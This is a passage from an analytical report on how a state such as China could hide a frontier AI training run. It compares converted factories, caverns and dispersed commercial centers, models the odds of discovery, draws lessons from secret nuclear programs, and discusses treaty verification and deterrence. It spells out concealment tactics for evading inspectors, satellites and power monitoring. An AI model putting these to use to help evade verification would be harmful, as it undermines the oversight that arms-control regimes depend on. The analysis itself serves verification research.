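|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing commercial data center | 3 | 100% | 3.0 | 6 |
| Converted factory | 6–18 | 100% | 3.0 | 9–21 |
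| 14 existing small centers, exchange at every step | 6 | 95% | 3.1 | 9 |
| 14 existing small centers, DiLoCo | 6 | 59% | 5.0 | 11 |
| New cavern | 46–58 | 100% | 3.0 | 49–61 |

The six months for linking existing centers is a guess, because public runs on machines from different owners, such as INTELLECT-1, have been far smaller than the small case. The cavern estimate is the 34 months that Horinger took plus one or two years of digging, and a state in a hurry might do both faster.

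Efficiency matters more in longer runs. A job that needs a year on one campus would take about 20 months at 59% efficiency, so the lost time would exceed a six-month building delay. Efficiency would also matter more if there were inspections. Kimpson and colleagues found that the strongest method of hiding training from a power meter needs 93% more computing for the same result, which would extend a 90-day run to 174 days. Even then, the training remained undetected after a day in only about one run in seven.

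The same approach works for money. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, the small case's chips are worth $4.8 million a day, so

extra cost ≈ extra construction + $4.8 million × (days the chips wait + extra days of running).

The 16 extra days cost about $76 million. If the chips sat in a warehouse for six months while crews finished the site, the loss would be about $880 million, nearly six times the estimated cost of excavating a cavern. The state can avoid most of this loss by having the chips delivered last. In the large case, each day of delay costs $48 million.

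### The chance that somebody finds a site

Suppose observers have the same chance *p* of finding any one site in a year, and the state runs *n* sites for *t* years. A site escapes for one year with probability 1 − *p*, and the effort stays entirely hidden only if every site escapes every year. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one find is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nt*).

| Sites | Yearly chance per site | Average number of finds in two years | Chance of at least one find |
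|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0.3 | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 1% | 2 | 87% |

The yearly chances are illustrative because nobody has measured them, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Splitting a run makes discovery less likely only if the chance per site falls faster than the number of sites rises. To match the 28% for one site, each of ten sites would need a yearly chance of 1.6%, and each of a hundred would need 0.16%. Keeping each site below 10 MW may reduce the risk of detection by satellite that much, but it is much less likely to do the same for the risk of a leak, because even a small site needs staff.

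The two years should include construction, because a longer build gives observers more time to discover the project. If the chance of discovery is 15% a year, a single site that takes six months from decision to finished model has an 8% chance of being discovered. A cavern that takes 49 to 61 months has a 49% to 56% chance.

An analyst can also use different yearly chances of discovery for construction and operation. If observers have a 20% yearly chance of spotting a cavern during four years of digging and a 5% yearly chance during a three-month training run, the total chance is 1 − 0.8⁴ × 0.95^0.25, or about 60%, and almost all of it comes from the digging. For a converted factory, most of the chance would come from operation, because the cooling equipment stays outside while the chips run.

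### Where the formula misleads

Discoveries of different sites are rarely independent. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that foreign analysts have a method that works against this kind of site, giving them a 50% yearly chance of finding each one, and that otherwise they find nothing. The average is still 5% a year per site. But with ten sites over two years, the chance of at least one discovery is about 10%, compared with 64% if discoveries were independent, because in nine cases out of ten every site is safe. If analysts do find one site, they are likely to find several. A spy in the office that assigns the chips could expose all of them in a day.

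The formula also counts the discovery of any site as a failure, although a small site may reveal nothing about the rest of the pool. Local police who found a room with 1,000 chips might take it for an ordinary company's servers. If only one find in five exposed the larger effort, the chance of discovery in the hundred-site case would fall from 87% to 33%, close to the figure for a single site. The result therefore depends heavily on how much investigators could learn about the other sites from each site's staff and records, which outsiders would find very hard to estimate.

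False alarms are the other weakness. Suppose China has 1,000 guarded or power-hungry sites worth investigating, and one of them hosts the training run. A method that flags the real site 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time would produce about 50 false alarms, so a flagged site would have less than a 2% chance of being the right one. If a second, equally accurate and independent method also flagged it, the chance would rise to about 25%, and a third would raise it to about 85%. But real methods are rarely independent. For example, an analyst who mistook a chemical plant for a data center because of the cooling towers in a satellite photograph would be misled by an infrared image of the same towers too.

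In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation, American inspectors visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. A closed site in China could remain under suspicion indefinitely, because nobody could visit to check. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap to collect but also flood analysts with noise and disinformation. It concludes that human sources will become more important. If so, more satellites and sensors might raise more suspicions without making it much more likely that analysts could confirm one.

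### How long secret nuclear programs lasted

Secret nuclear programs offer the nearest test of these assumptions, because several states spent heavily on hiding large industrial sites from capable intelligence services.

| Program | Who did not know | How long | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Germany, Japan and the American public | About 3 years | The United States announced it after bombing Hiroshima |
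| Iraq's calutrons | Inspectors and, as far as is known, Western intelligence | About 9 years | A defector and inspectors, after Iraq lost a war |
| Natanz, Iran | The public and inspectors | About 2 years | An Iranian exile group, in 2002 |
| Fordow, Iran | The public and inspectors | About 3 years | Western intelligence, in 2009 |
| Syria's reactor | Inspectors and, for most of the time, Israel and the United States | About 6 years | Photographs from inside the building |

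The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people at its peak. German intelligence never learned what they were building, but the Soviet Union did, through spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. An analyst who estimates *p* therefore has to specify who might discover the project, because the US government could know about a Chinese training run that Epoch AI had missed.

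Iraq's case is the most encouraging for a Chinese planner. Iraq used calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. Most Western experts considered the method obsolete, so few were looking for it. The main plant, at Tarmiya, received electricity through buried cables from a substation several kilometers away. The substation's capacity was about 150 MW, enough for the small case on H100s. The plant had no security fence because it stood inside a larger military zone. International inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear center at Tuwaitha without learning of the program. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had identified two nuclear targets, but inspectors later found more than twenty sites. However, commercial satellites could not yet take images as sharp as those anyone can buy today.

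Syria and Iran each hid the purpose of a secret nuclear site for longer than they hid its existence. Syria gave its reactor a plain outer shell and buried the pipes for carrying cooling water from the Euphrates. American analysts saw the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. Israel obtained photographs of the reactor in spring 2007 and bombed the site that September. Iran hid centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) inside a mountain at Fordow, but American officials said afterwards that they had been watching the site for years.

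These cases allow a very rough estimate of *p*. Excluding the Manhattan Project, four programs stayed hidden for a total of about 20 years before all four were exposed, which gives a 20% chance of discovery per program per year. Over two years, that is a 36% chance, compared with 28% for one site at a yearly rate of 15%. But the list includes only programs that somebody found, and adding one that ran undetected for ten years would lower the yearly rate to 13%. Intelligence services also knew about some sites before the public did, and counting those earlier discoveries would raise the rate. A yearly chance of 10% to 20% for one large site is a reasonable starting point, but it should not be treated as a measurement.

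*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviewed the wider record and found that early international safeguards, especially before the 1990s, repeatedly missed undeclared sites because they concentrated on declared ones. Yet in every case, other countries discovered the weapons program or the state abandoned it before it produced a weapon. Later systems, including those for the American-Russian missile treaties, had no known major failures. That record depends on the long interval between starting a program and finishing a bomb, and a training run would give observers much less time.

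AI training differs from these nuclear programs in other ways, most of which make it easier to hide. Uranium work leaves particles that inspectors can collect years later, whereas the operator of a finished training run can copy the model to disks and return the chips to ordinary work. A hall full of AI chips in China could have hundreds of innocent explanations, compared with few for a hall full of centrifuges. Iraq, Iran and Syria also relied on foreign suppliers and had promised to accept inspections, while China makes most of what it would need and has promised nothing comparable on AI. Electricity use, however, is harder to hide for AI training than for most of these programs. A centrifuge plant like Fordow needs a few megawatts at most, far less than the small case, and only the Manhattan Project and Iraq had to hide a load of similar size.

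### The AI Futures Project's estimates

The most detailed public estimates for a covert Chinese AI project come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group published its scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040* describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centers.

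The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". A reader quotes this passage in a comment under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on further research. The same reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and another comment adds that this is before allowing for later detection.

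That median is more than twice Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It is higher because the scenario assumes the world has far more chips than it does today. If 1.5 million is near the middle of the percentage range, the world total in the scenario would be roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, about ten times Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million. Between 0.1% and 1.4% of Epoch AI's count is 20,000 to 280,000 H100-equivalents. The small case, at 0.5%, would fall inside that range, and the large case, at 5%, would be well above it.

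Those percentages assume an agreement that does not exist. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the agreement's conditions in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to data centers that each side could audit. Alexander writes that the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips by checking customer records and spotting giant sites. Today American auditors have no right to enter Chinese data centers or chip factories. Without an agreement, China could gather more than the 1.4%, mostly without breaking any rule.

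"Unambiguous evidence" is also a strict standard. American intelligence could strongly suspect a site and still lack such evidence, so the estimate is closer to the chance of avoiding proof than of escaping notice.

The AI Futures Project also estimates how much having fewer chips would slow a covert effort. Its best guess is that with a tenth of the computing for research, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, would go six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation held for larger reductions, a project with 1.5% of the world's computing would progress about 26 times more slowly than one with all of it, with a range of 10 to 44. That roughly fits Alexander's statement that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

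The sixfold figure applies to a long research program and should not go into the formula for a single run. A pooled run with a tenth of the chips does a tenth of the calculations in the same time, and it can start from published methods. A hidden run on the scale of the small case could therefore produce a useful model within a year and still be far too small to overtake the leaders over several years.

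The AI Futures Project says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the two sides would still have to trust each side's initial declaration of how many chips it has, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He therefore rejects the claim that they would not have to trust each other. He adds that, by the project's own account, many of the essential systems do not exist yet.

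Koopmanschap and Barten agree with the AI Futures Project that controlling new chips is the easier task. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part of an agreement to fail as training needs fewer chips. Estimates of the hidden share and of what it could do will therefore become outdated quickly.

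### Whether rivals would see a project in time

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival close to building AI that would let it dominate other countries has a strong reason to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks on the training or physical attacks on the data centers. Since every government knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. A state can't threaten a project it doesn't know about, so the theory works only if *p* is high.

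There are good reasons to think discovery is likely, at least for a large project. A gigawatt site is hard to hide, few factories make the chips, and hundreds of engineers would have to understand the work. Scher and Thiergart expect spies, accidental leaks and whistleblowers to help expose secret AI development, and they think these methods could be used within a year. Baker and colleagues add that the suppliers of a data center's many specialized parts could reveal its existence through public statements or private documents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, rejects the objection that countries would cheat with covert projects. It argues partly that few people have the skills for frontier AI, and that many of them would face strong pressure from colleagues not to join a secret project.

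The objections are that a state can bury a project, disperse it or lead others to misread it. Scher and Thiergart concede that instruments that detect underground construction may not be able to tell a data center from anything else. Baker and colleagues expect that satellites, open sources and inspections would have difficulty detecting well-hidden sites with strong security, or training spread across many small clusters. A rival might also mistake the secret run for a cloud company's ordinary business, or attack a commercial data center that it wrongly believed to be a weapons project. Such an attack could start the conflict that the theory is meant to prevent.

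Timing also weakens deterrence. Israel took about half a year to go from photographs to an attack on Syria's reactor. The small case in an existing commercial data center might take six months from decision to finished model, so a rival that spotted it on the first day and moved at the same pace would be ready to attack only when the model was about finished. Bombing a site in China would also be far more dangerous than bombing one in Syria. Cyberattacks would be faster and less likely to start a war, but the attacker would need access to machines that the operator could disconnect from outside networks.

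Even so, deterrence does not need certain detection. If *P* is the chance of discovery in time, *G* the value of success and *L* the loss from being caught, hiding the run makes sense only when (1 − *P*) × *G* is greater than *P* × *L*. Success has to be worth at least 0.4 times the loss if the chance of discovery is 28%, 1.8 times if it is 64%, and about 6.5 times if it is 87%. A heavy enough penalty could deter a project that would probably have stayed secret, but only if the leadership believes the threat. A government that sees AI dominance as a matter of survival may also place an extremely high value on *G*, which would make it harder to deter.

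The two sides disagree partly because they are considering projects of different sizes. The evidence that a project would be visible is strongest for gigawatt campuses, while the doubts mostly concern smaller or divided projects. Deterrence could therefore work against an attempt to overtake the American frontier but fail to stop a hidden training run the size of the small case.

### Combining ways of hiding

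If a state uses several methods together, construction delays that run in parallel add only as much time as the longest one, while efficiencies multiply. Each site also adds to the chance of discovery. If a cavern project with a 15% yearly chance of discovery lasted four years, and ten commercial sites, each with a 1% yearly chance, helped for six months, the total chance would be 50%, compared with 48% for the cavern alone. Because the cavern creates nearly all the risk, better cover at the commercial sites would reduce the total very little.

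Two methods of concealment work well together when one provides an innocent explanation for evidence the other leaves. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* describes an underground site that generates its own power and whose construction is disguised as mining or civil engineering. Mining would explain the rubble and trucks, and a site without a grid connection leaves no utility records. The site would still need to get rid of its heat, and a mine that never shipped ore would eventually look odd.

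Commercial cover also works well with many sites, because China already has plenty of centers of suitable size. The state would need no new buildings, which could shorten the building delay to about six months, and traffic between the centers would attract little suspicion. But the effort would involve more owners, engineers and records. If each of 27 centers had a 1% chance per year of being discovered, the chance of at least one discovery over a total of nine months would be 18%. At 3% per year, it would be 46%. The cover story at each center therefore matters more than whether there are 20 or 30 centers.

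Other pairs of methods cancel each other's benefits. Soldiers at the gate would ruin a site's cover as an ordinary cloud company's property, and a published list of customers would weaken a military base's excuse for keeping inspectors out. Dividing a training run among many caverns would require much more digging, although small sites hardly need to be underground. A 9 MW site doesn't need a smelter's huge power supply to hide it, since many factories could do so. Low-communication training adds nothing at a single campus, where the chips can exchange results at full speed.

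China could also split the work and hide only the most sensitive part. During reinforcement learning, the 20,000 H100-equivalents that update the model could sit at a protected site while 80,000 produce attempts in commercial centers. The protected part would draw only 26 MW on H100s, or about 42 MW on today's Ascends, so it might fit in an existing tunnel. But the commercial centers would need fresh copies of the model every few minutes. A spy could then steal the model from the least protected center, and the constant transfers would leave a trail back to the tunnel.
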